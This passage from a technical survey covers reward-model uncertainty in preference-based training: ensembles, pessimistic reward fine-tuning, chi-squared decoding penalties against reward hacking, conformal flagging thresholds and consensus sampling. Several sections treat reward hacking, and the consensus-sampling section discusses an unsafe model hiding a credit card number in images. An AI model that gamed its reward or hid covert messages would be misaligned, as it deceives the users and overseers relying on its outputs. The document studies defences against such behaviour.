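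The spread of an ensemble's scores may not reveal disagreement that comes from annotators rather than from missing data. If half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, a reward model that gives each response one score will learn a compromise. With enough comparisons, every member of the ensemble will learn the same compromise, so the spread will be small even though half the annotators dislike the result.

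In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) call missing information about annotators hidden context. They describe an earlier Bayesian method, B-REx, which draws many plausible reward functions and uses them to bound a policy's performance with high confidence and detect reward hacking. But they argue that B-REx often depends on a faulty assumption about how people choose, similar to the one in the Bradley-Terry model. Their own method searches for a set of reward functions or policies that suit different groups, without knowing which annotator belongs to which group.

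### The uncertainty of a weighted request

The experiments by Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues used a single reward for each task. A requested trade-off combines several rewards, so its uncertainty depends on the weights. If *e* is the list of errors in a response's estimated scores and *C* is the covariance matrix of those errors, the variance of the error in the weighted score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot e) = w^{\top} C\, w = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2\,w_1 w_2\,\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

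The expanded version is for two objectives, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors and ρ is their correlation. Suppose the errors are independent, so ρ is zero, and their standard deviations are 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness. For a request of 90% harmlessness, the combined error has a variance of 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.036, and so a standard deviation of 0.19. For a request of 90% helpfulness, the standard deviation is 0.54.

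The table gives the standard deviation for other requests and correlations.

| Request | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% harmless | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% harmless, 10% helpful | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 75% harmless, 25% helpful | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 50% each | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 10% harmless, 90% helpful | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The two reward models' errors are positively correlated if, for example, both overrate long answers, and the mistakes then add up. They are negatively correlated if, for example, the harmlessness model overrates refusals while the helpfulness model underrates them, so the mistakes partly cancel. Correlation makes little difference when one objective has nearly all the weight, but it changes which request is the most reliable. That request gives harmlessness 90% of the weight if the errors are independent,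 100% if their correlation is 0.8, and about 77% if it is −0.8.

Whether a standard deviation is too large depends on the expected gain. Suppose both 90% requests have an estimated gain of 0.8 over the reference policy, and a cautious rule subtracts two standard deviations from that estimate. If the errors are independent, the request for harmlessness still has a gain of 0.42 and passes, while the request for helpfulness drops to −0.28 and fails.

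An ensemble can estimate this uncertainty in four steps:

1. Generate a response for the requested weights and another from the reference policy, using the same prompt.
2. Have each member score both responses on every objective, and subtract the reference scores.
3. Combine each member's differences using the requested weights.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the results across members.

The first step is necessary because *C* isn't the same for every response, and different weights lead the policy to write different responses.

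The third step gives the same result as *w*ᵀ*Cw* with *C* estimated from the members, but only if each member's scores belong together. If a developer trains five harmlessness models and five helpfulness models separately, pairing them is arbitrary and the estimated correlation is meaningless. Training each member on all the objectives avoids this. Even then, five members give a poor estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is zero and the errors are normally distributed, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a value of 0.8 or −0.8 could easily be due to chance. A cautious developer could assume a correlation of 1, in which case the uncertainty is the weighted average of the individual errors, or 0.40 for equal weights.

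Shared errors are still a problem. If all five members overrate long answers by the same amount, the estimated *C* is zero for that error, whatever trade-off the user requests.

### Building caution into the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower doubtful scores during training instead of measuring disagreement afterwards. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to solve

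$$\min_r \max_\pi\; \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \eta\, L(r)$$

where *V_r*(π) is the average score that reward model *r* gives to policy π, *L*(*r*) is its ordinary training loss on the comparisons, and η sets the weight of that loss. The policy tries to find responses that the reward model scores highly, while the reward model tries to lower their scores relative to the reference policy's.

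In each round, the software generates several candidates for each prompt and picks the one the current reward model scores highest. It then updates the reward model to lower that response's score relative to the reference response, while still fitting the human comparisons. The score stays fairly high if annotators often preferred similar responses, because lowering it makes the model fit the comparisons worse. If they never judged anything similar, the comparisons do little to keep the score from falling. Xu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy of the same kind that the data cover well.

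The PET experiments used Reddit summaries and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. Choosing the best of 64 summaries gave a win rate of 32.0% with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. The next table shows the reinforcement learning results.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
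|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one didn't. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points better than ordinary training with a penalty, so on this task it is more useful as another way to prevent overoptimisation than as a way to get a better policy. It had a clearer advantage in a test where models completed film reviews, scoring 98.3% for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a penalty and 95.0% for DPO.

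The results also suggest that KL divergence is a poor detector of unsupported responses. The policy with a divergence of 114.0 did slightly better than the one with 9.2, so a limit on divergence would have rejected a good policy.

PET doesn't produce a warning by itself, because its output is still a single score. A developer could compare scores before and after fine-tuning and flag the requests whose responses lost the most, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this. PET also lowers the scores of only the responses its search finds. For requested trade-offs, the search would have to cover many weights, because a search at equal weights might miss the responses that score highest when helpfulness gets 90% of the weight.

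### The reward implicit in a DPO model

A policy trained with DPO defines a reward model, even though DPO doesn't train a separate one. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)), so a response scores highly if training made it more likely. A developer could therefore build a detector from DPO models alone, for example by measuring how much several of them disagree.

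In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these rewards with explicit ones, which apply a scoring layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and were trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. The table shows how often each ranked a pair of responses correctly.

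| Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the probability of specific words. Making "I agree" more likely can make "That's right" less likely, although both mean much the same. In contrast, training an explicit reward model to score one response higher also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, even if they use different words.

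In a small controlled experiment, models were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit rewards still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly.

For a detector based on disagreement, 2% accuracy is worse than 50%. At 50%, the models might rank the same pairs differently, and their disagreement could serve as a warning. An average of 2% across four language models and three random seeds means that nearly all of them ranked the same pairs incorrectly, so an ensemble would have agreed on the wrong ranking.

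The experiment used only eight training responses, so it exaggerates what would happen with a large dataset. The implicit rewards also did better on mathematics and code after training on general conversation, which means neither kind of reward is always more reliable on unfamiliar data. But a requested trade-off often changes how a model words its answer to a familiar question. That seems closer to the paraphrasing test, so explicit rewards are probably the safer basis for a detector.

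## Conservative decoding: limiting how far the output moves from familiar responses

Conservative decoding limits how much more often the system returns a response than the reference policy would, because reward models tend to be least reliable on responses the reference policy rarely produces. It doesn't require a way to detect unsupported requests and, as with best-of-N, a new request doesn't require retraining.

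### Why best-of-N eventually selects the errors

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three responses to a prompt. The common response has a probability of 0.90 and a predicted reward of 0.5, the less common one 0.09 and 0.7, and the rare one 0.01 and 1.0. The first two predictions are right, but the rare response has a true reward of 0. Best-of-N returns the rare response whenever it appears among the *N* candidates.

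| *N* | Chance of returning the rare response | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.523 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.659 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.890 | 0.256 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Increasing *N* helps at first because sampling finds the less common response more often. As *N* grows further, sampling mostly finds the error, while the predicted reward keeps rising.

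Here the reward model is wrong about one in a hundred of the reference policy's responses, so its mean squared error on them, ε², is only 0.01. But best-of-*N* can return a response up to *N* times as often as the reference policy would, so the mean squared error on the selected responses can be up to *N* times as large. Huang and colleagues therefore bound the shortfall in true reward by one term that grows as √(*N*ε²) and another that shrinks roughly as *C*/*N*, where *C* is the average probability ratio between the policy we want to match and the reference policy.

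Even with the best choice of *N*, best-of-N can leave a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible methods leave one on the order of ε. If ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and the effect of *C*. Best-of-N reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if both the average and the largest ratio are small.

A developer could try to stop at the right *N* using HedgeTune, a procedure from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) for finding the best setting of best-of-N and similar methods. However, the right *N* can differ between prompts, and would also change with the requested weights if one objective's reward model had larger errors than another's.

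### The chi-squared penalty

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the number of candidates from the degree of caution. It aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(C^{\pi} - 1)$$

where *r̂* is the predicted reward and *C*^π is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. The solution is

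$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\}$$

The number λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Any response with a predicted reward below λ gets zero probability. Above λ, the multiplier rises linearly with predicted reward, rather than exponentially as it does with a KL penalty.

For the same three responses with β = 0.1, the average predicted reward under the reference policy is 0.523, so λ is 0.523 − 0.1 = 0.423. The multipliers are 0.77, 2.77 and 5.77. The table compares the two penalties. Its last column again assumes that the rare response is worthless.

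| Rule | Common | Less common | Rare | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.523 | 0.513 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 69.3% | 24.9% | 5.8% | 0.579 | 0.521 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 0.787 | 0.300 |
| KL, β = 0.215 | 73.1% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 0.579 | 0.495 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.0142 | 0.0% | 71.0% | 29.0% | 0.787 | 0.497 |

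At β = 0.1, the rare response gets about 6% under the chi-squared rule and 49% under the KL rule. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the same β doesn't have the same strength in both formulas. A fairer comparison sets each β so that both rules reach the same predicted reward. At a predicted reward of 0.579, the rare response gets 5.8% under chi-squared and 8.3% under KL. This much smaller difference is still enough to put the KL policy's true reward below the reference policy's and the chi-squared policy's above it. At 0.787, the figures are 29% and 49%.

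The last row also shows that a weak chi-squared penalty can remove the most familiar response. The penalty mainly limits large increases in the probability of rare responses and does much less to preserve common ones.

Chi-squared suits this problem because it directly limits the reward model's error on the policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most √(*C*^π·ε²), and the penalty increases with *C*^π. In the example with β = 0.1, *C*^π is 1.56 under chi-squared, which limits the average error to 0.12, and the actual error is 0.06. Under KL, *C*^π is 24.3, and the limit and the actual error are both 0.49.

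### Sampling and guarantee

The software can't list every possible response, so it approximates the solution by sampling:

1. Draw *N* responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the multipliers average 1 across these responses.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier.
4. Return the first one accepted.

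The largest multiplier in the example is 5.77, so the software needs about six candidates on average. It accepts the common response 13% of the time, the less common one 48% of the time and the rare one always. With the KL rule at the same β, it would need about 49 candidates. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the chi-squared multiplier cannot exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 here, while the limit for KL is about 22,000.

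If no candidate passes, the algorithm samples a new response from the reference policy. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-*N* choice instead, which is less cautious. They expected this to do little harm, because the fallback is needed mostly when *N* is small.

For any comparison policy with an average ratio of *C*, they prove that the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

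$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The second and third terms measure the loss from too much and too little caution, respectively. Setting β to ε/√*C* makes them equal. For example, if *C* is 4 and ε is 0.05, the best β is 0.025 and each term equals 0.1. The total then matches, up to a constant, the lower bound that applies to every selection method. In some cases, no choice of β lets a KL penalty match that bound.

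The guarantee requires bounded rewards and enough candidates, roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor when rewards run from 0 to 1. Drawing more candidates than that never raises the shortfall above the bound. A developer who doesn't know *C* and ε has to tune β, but can then make *N* as large as the available compute allows.

For offline preference data, the main weakness of the guarantee is that it takes ε, the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, as given. That error is small only if the annotations cover those responses. If annotators judged text from a different model, a response can be common under the reference policy even though no annotator judged anything like it, and the penalty would still treat it as safe.

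### Results on maths and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions whose answers a program can check: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They used four reward models and drew about 20,000 responses to each question. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy, with the reward models in order of size.

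| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

The published tables contain 44 comparisons of this kind across four language models. Pessimism did better in 28, worse in 15 and equally well in one. It did better in 20 of the 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only eight of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

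The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β but a fixed *N* of 8,192 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performs similarly when *N* is well chosen. The three-response example is consistent with this, since best-of-12 has a true reward of 0.564 and the best possible β gives 0.548. So InferenceTimePessimism mainly helps by protecting against a bad choice of *N* when the reward model is weak.

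Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong scoring hides some of the advantage, because with such scoring the average and largest ratios for the best policy are equal, and best-of-N also has a good guarantee. A small test with open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the methods. None of the tests involved a requested trade-off.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Training can include the same kind of caution. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) change one line of DPO, replacing log *z* with *z* + log *z*, where *z* is the ratio π/π_ref for a response.

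The extra *z* makes large ratios unnecessary. Suppose the comparisons imply that one response beats another by one point, and β is 0.1. If the losing response keeps its reference probability, DPO has to make the winner about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model to represent that lead, while the new formula has to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

They prove that single-policy coverage is enough for this method, which is not true of DPO. The proof assumes that the recorded responses came from the reference policy, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. The bound grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. As with InferenceTimePessimism, the ideal β depends on unknown quantities, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

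The training-time version uses a fixed β, so changing the caution for a particular requested trade-off would require another model or one that takes β as an input. InferenceTimePessimism can use a different β for each request.

### Raising the penalty for poorly covered requests

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested a penalty that adapts to each prompt. Their method moves between KL and chi-squared according to the candidates' predicted scores. From the highest scores, it estimates a number κ, which is large when many candidates score close to the maximum. It then sets

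$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

where α = 1 gives the KL penalty, α = 2 gives chi-squared, and κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. A prompt with a κ three times the median gets an α of 1.75. The method reached higher true rewards than fixed chi-squared pessimism and avoided the late decline of best-of-N in tests with up to 1,024 candidates.

Their comparison may make the chi-squared rule look more cautious than it is. As printed, their version multiplies each reference probability by the predicted reward divided by a constant, without subtracting λ. The constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, so the rare response in the example would get a probability of 1.9% no matter how weak the penalty is. If the experiments used that formula, they tested a stricter rule than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

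Best-of-Tails doesn't measure coverage. If the reward model gives confident, tightly grouped scores to responses unlike any that annotators judged, κ does not indicate that such judgements are missing.

A developer could instead tie β to the coverage of the request. The following rule is a proposal, and none of the experiments described here tested it. Let *n(w)* be the number of annotated responses, to similar prompts, that resemble what the system would write for the requested weights. Let β₀ be the penalty tuned on a well-covered request with *n₀* such responses. Then

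$$\beta(w) = \beta_0\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{n(w)}}$$

The square root follows from the guarantee because, for a given *C*, the best β is proportional to ε, and statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations. If *n₀* is 1,000 and *n(w)* is 10, β rises from 0.1 to 1. The rare response's probability then drops from 5.8% to 1.5%, close to the reference policy's 1%. With no relevant annotations, the system would return the reference policy's response.

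A reward-model ensemble could replace the count. In the earlier example with independent errors, the standard deviation was 0.19 for a request of 90% harmlessness and 0.54 for 90% helpfulness, so β would be about 2.8 times as large for the second request.

"Coverage" has to mean coverage by annotations here, because poor coverage by the reference policy lowers the best β instead of raising it. If the reference policy rarely writes what the user wants, a strong penalty makes the request unattainable. With ε at 0.05, the best β falls from 0.025 when *C* is 4 to 0.005 when *C* is 100. A request for a complete safety manual could be poorly covered by both the annotations and the reference policy, and then no β works well. With *C* at 100 and the same ε, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before the constant is included.

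A developer could test the proposal by removing the annotations for some kinds of response, as was done with preferences in the robot experiments, and retraining the reward models. They would then use fresh human judgements to compare the varying β with a fixed one at the same average *C*^π. If the varying β did no better, the coverage estimate would be adding nothing useful.

### Guarding against the worst weights

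A system can also be cautious about the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, present a method called RMOD for cases where nobody knows the right balance. It takes no weights from the user and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\; \lambda\, w\cdot V(\pi) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *V* lists the expected final score on each objective. Here λ multiplies the reward, so a larger value means less caution about leaving the reference policy.

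The software builds the response in blocks, usually of 16 tokens. For each block, it draws 16 candidates from the reference policy, and trained networks predict how each would affect the final scores. It then shifts weight towards the objective that is doing worst and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted prediction. As λ increases, the weights go from nearly equal to almost entirely on that objective.

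On HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4o scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the reference policy's response. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and the same decoding with equal weights won 57.6%. If the judge scored all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. Finding the weights added about 4% to the time per token. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses. That model won 57.9% of the time and was about ten times as fast.

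RMOD doesn't protect against sparse preference data, because its minimisation changes only the weights, not the scores. Suppose one candidate scores 0.6 on both objectives and another scores 0.7 on both, but annotators have judged many responses like the first and none like the second. The second has the higher weighted score under every weighting, however unreliable its scores are. The KL term penalises candidates that are unlikely under the reference model, but it doesn't depend on which responses annotators judged. A method that protected against sparse data would minimise over the reward functions that fit the comparisons, as the pessimistic rule for linear rewards does.

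Which objective is worst also depends on how the scores are scaled. Because scores have no natural zero, subtracting one from every harmlessness score could make harmlessness the worst objective. Standardising the scores would settle this, but it means choosing for the user how the objectives compare.

RMOD could still be a reasonable fallback when the requested weights are unusable but the scores are reliable. The user would have to accept a response that doesn't depend on those weights, so someone who wants 80% helpfulness gets the same treatment as someone who wants 20%.

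### What caution costs

A conservative system keeps many of the reference policy's faults. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent response only once in 10,000 attempts. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared rule can make that response at most 11 times as likely, or about once in 900 attempts. With β = 1, the limit is once in 5,000. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for comparisons with policies that the reference policy covers poorly.

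Conservative decoding can also hurt performance when the reward model is good. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted ARMO-RM's scores for all the responses from one model. The highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so with enough candidates, plain best-of-N would always answer that question correctly, and a penalty could only reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that its own variant of best-of-N, which provably removes reward hacking, may be too conservative in practice.

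A user who requests a trade-off may also receive a different balance without being told. Suppose that, of the four responses about mixing cleaning products, the reference policy gives the plain refusal 50% of the time, the refusal with a warning 30%, the short guarded answer 18% and the full detail 2%. The table applies the chi-squared rule.

| Request | β | Refusal | Refusal with warning | Short answer | Full detail | Average harmlessness | Average helpfulness |
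|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% helpful | 0.1 | 0.0% | 35.5% | 55.5% | 9.0% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 80% helpful | 1 | 43.5% | 31.5% | 22.3% | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 80% harmless | 0.1 | 59.0% | 23.4% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

With the stronger penalty, a user who asks for 80% helpfulness gets one of the two refusals about three quarters of the time. The average scores are much closer to those for the opposite request, 80% harmlessness, than to those for the same request with a weaker penalty. In effect, the penalty substitutes a different request, although the prompt still contains the user's numbers. Robust Preference Selection also generates responses for requests the user didn't make, but it chooses among them using the user's original weights.

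The software has already scored the candidates on every objective, so it can calculate the average scores under the usual β and the raised one. If the averages differ by more than a set amount, it could warn the user that the answer is more cautious than requested because few human judgements cover this kind of response.

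## Refusing the request: calibrated thresholds and samplers that abstain

When the data may not support a requested trade-off, a system can warn the user, openly substitute another trade-off, pass the request to a person, or refuse it. The right choice depends partly on how often its flags are wrong, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

### Four responses to a flagged request

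Suppose a toxicologist asks for 95% helpfulness on a question about mixing cleaning products, and the annotations only support requests up to 80%.

| Response | What the toxicologist receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the request with a warning | An answer written for 95% helpfulness, and a note that few human judgements cover this balance | The warning doesn't make the answer any better |
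| Substitute the nearest supported trade-off and say so | An answer written for 80% helpfulness, and a note about the change | The answer may leave out what the toxicologist needs |
| Pass the request to a person | An answer that a reviewer has written or approved | It is slower and costs more |
| Refuse | No answer, or a default answer with a note that the requested balance isn't available | A needless refusal withholds a good answer |

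A warning is enough when the user can check the answer or when a poor answer would do little harm. Passing the request to a person makes more sense when mistakes are serious and someone qualified is available.

Some of the systems described earlier, such as the Constrained Decision Transformer and the robot planner MODULI without its adapter, already replace the requested trade-off without notifying the user. A note that gives only the new weights may not be very informative. In the example of the four responses about cleaning products, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 65% to 60% changes the best response from one with full chemical detail to a short, guarded one. The note should therefore describe how the answer has changed.

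Of the methods described so far, only Latham and Moharrami's cautious algorithm comes close to refusing a trade-off for lack of data, but it does so while computing a policy, not when a user sends a request.

### Setting a threshold with a conformal p-value

A detector gives each request a score, such as the distance to the nearest annotated responses or the disagreement among reward models. The developer then has to choose how high a score must be to trigger a flag. A conformal p-value turns this into a choice of false-alarm rate, by comparing the new score with the scores of *n* ordinary requests that the data are known to support. These requests form the calibration set:

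$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

If 3 of 199 calibration requests score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 4/200, or 0.02. A 5% rule flags every request with a *p* of 0.05 or less, so it flags this one.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the new request itself. If the new request is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The rule flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has probability 10/200, or 5%. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general result that, for an ordinary request, the chance that *p* is at most β is no more than β.

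This reasoning works for any score, but it requires the new request and the calibration requests to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. If a homework service signs up a thousand toxicologists, their requests will differ from the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate may no longer be 5%. The developer also can't calibrate on requests used to build the detector. If the score is the distance to the nearest training request, every training request has a distance of zero, so almost any new request would look unusual.

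A 5% rule needs at least 19 calibration scores to be able to flag anything. With only ten, the lowest possible *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Even with enough scores, the 5% false-alarm rate is only an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the usual p-values can mislead a large fraction of the people who have an "unlucky" set. About one set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 7% with 199 calibration requests, or above about 5.6% with 1,999. The paper also constructs stricter p-values that, with high probability, are valid for the calibration set in use.

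### What the threshold leaves open

The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary requests but doesn't ensure that the detector will catch unsupported ones. A detector that scored requests at random would meet the 5% limit exactly but catch only 5% of the unsupported requests. A real detector can do worse if its score is misleading, as when every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake.

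To estimate how many unsupported requests a detector catches, a developer needs examples of such requests. The developer can create them by deleting some of the annotations and retraining.

Most flags can be wrong even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsupported, and a detector catches 60% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 60 unsupported requests and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about 11% of its flags are correct.

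Conformal methods can also limit how often a system's answers are wrong. The developer collects questions whose correct answers are known, then looks for a confidence threshold above which few enough answers are wrong. But the limit applies only to new questions that are exchangeable with those used for calibration. Few or no comparable judgements exist for an unsupported trade-off, so the developer usually can't calibrate on similar cases, and the limit is least dependable for these requests, where it is most needed.

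*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests when open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters decline to answer short factual questions. It finds that an abstention rule calibrated on one dataset and applied to another can score worse than never answering.

### Consensus sampling

Another approach is to build abstention into how the system generates a response. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes doing this with several models, returning a response only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. The method is meant to address harms that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

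The developer has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum of *R* rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a response.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would write exactly that response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.

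If no response passes in *R* rounds, the software abstains.

With three models and *s* = 2, a response with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 has an 83% chance of acceptance (0.025 divided by 0.03). A response with probabilities of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001 has only a 1% chance. A single bad model therefore can't do much to get a harmful response accepted by giving it a high probability.

The safety guarantee follows from these steps. In any round, the chance of drawing a particular response and then accepting it equals the average of its *s* smallest probabilities, because the average over all *k* models cancels out. This can't exceed the average over the *s* safe models, whichever ones they are. Adding up all the unsafe responses and all the rounds gives

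$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write the definition down.

How often the software abstains depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no possible responses in common. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of the three models are safe, and those two overlap by at least 0.2. Each round then has at least a 10% chance of returning a response, so the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. The table also gives the risk bound for safe models that each produce an unsafe response once in 100,000 attempts.

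| Rounds | Highest chance of abstaining | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 | 12% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 |

More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the safety guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce either abstentions or worst-case risk without increasing the other.

They tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four rounds. However, the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the test gives no evidence about how much different models overlap.

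### Long responses and requested trade-offs

Overlap can shrink exponentially as responses get longer, because small differences in word choice accumulate. For example, if two models choose between two words at each step, one with 50-50 odds and the other with 60-40 odds, they overlap by 0.9 on a single word but by less than 0.007 on a text of 1,000 words. If the third model never writes anything the other two would, the software will abstain at least 85% of the time even with 50 rounds.

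Real models may do better than this, because a good model tends to stick with a convention once it has used it. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap in long texts even between models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap when answers are tightly constrained, as in yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the response.

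A developer could adapt consensus sampling to requested trade-offs, though it wasn't designed for them and this use is untested. The developer would train three preference-conditioned policies on separate parts of the annotations and give all three the same trade-off weights. As with an ensemble of reward models, the policies should agree where the annotations determine what a good response looks like. Elsewhere they may diverge, in which case the software would abstain.

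This method could fail in two ways. Policies that start from the same reference policy might all ignore an unfamiliar request and write what the reference policy would have written. They would then overlap a great deal, and the method would return a response that ignores the user's weights. The method could also abstain on a long response that the annotations cover well, only because the policies word it differently. It would probably be more useful for choosing among a few response types, such as a refusal, a short guarded answer or full detail, than for accepting exact texts.

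### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always gives the user an answer. It stores every rejected response and, if all *R* rounds fail, selects those that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the one with the highest total probability under the most favourable models.

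The paper tests both methods in simulations where an attacker controls some of the models. It reports that the new method raises the "safe rate", the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, from 12.56% to 77.42%. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. The table separates the outcomes, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
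|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 12.56% | 77.42% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 11.69% | 22.58% |
| No response | 75.75% | 0% |

The new method is much more useful, and a larger share of the responses it returns come from safe models. But it also returns responses from unsafe models about twice as often. Whether the new method is an improvement overall depends on how much harm an unsafe response does compared with no response.

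The new risk bound has an extra term, the chance that all *R* rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback response is unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible because repeated failure becomes unlikely as *R* grows. But for the 1,000-word texts above, the chance of failure after 50 rounds is still at least 85%, so the bound guarantees very little for long responses.

Abstention on a requested trade-off is useful information because it may mean that the policies disagree about the request. A developer who wants to always return an answer could still record when all the rounds fail and attach a warning to the fallback response.

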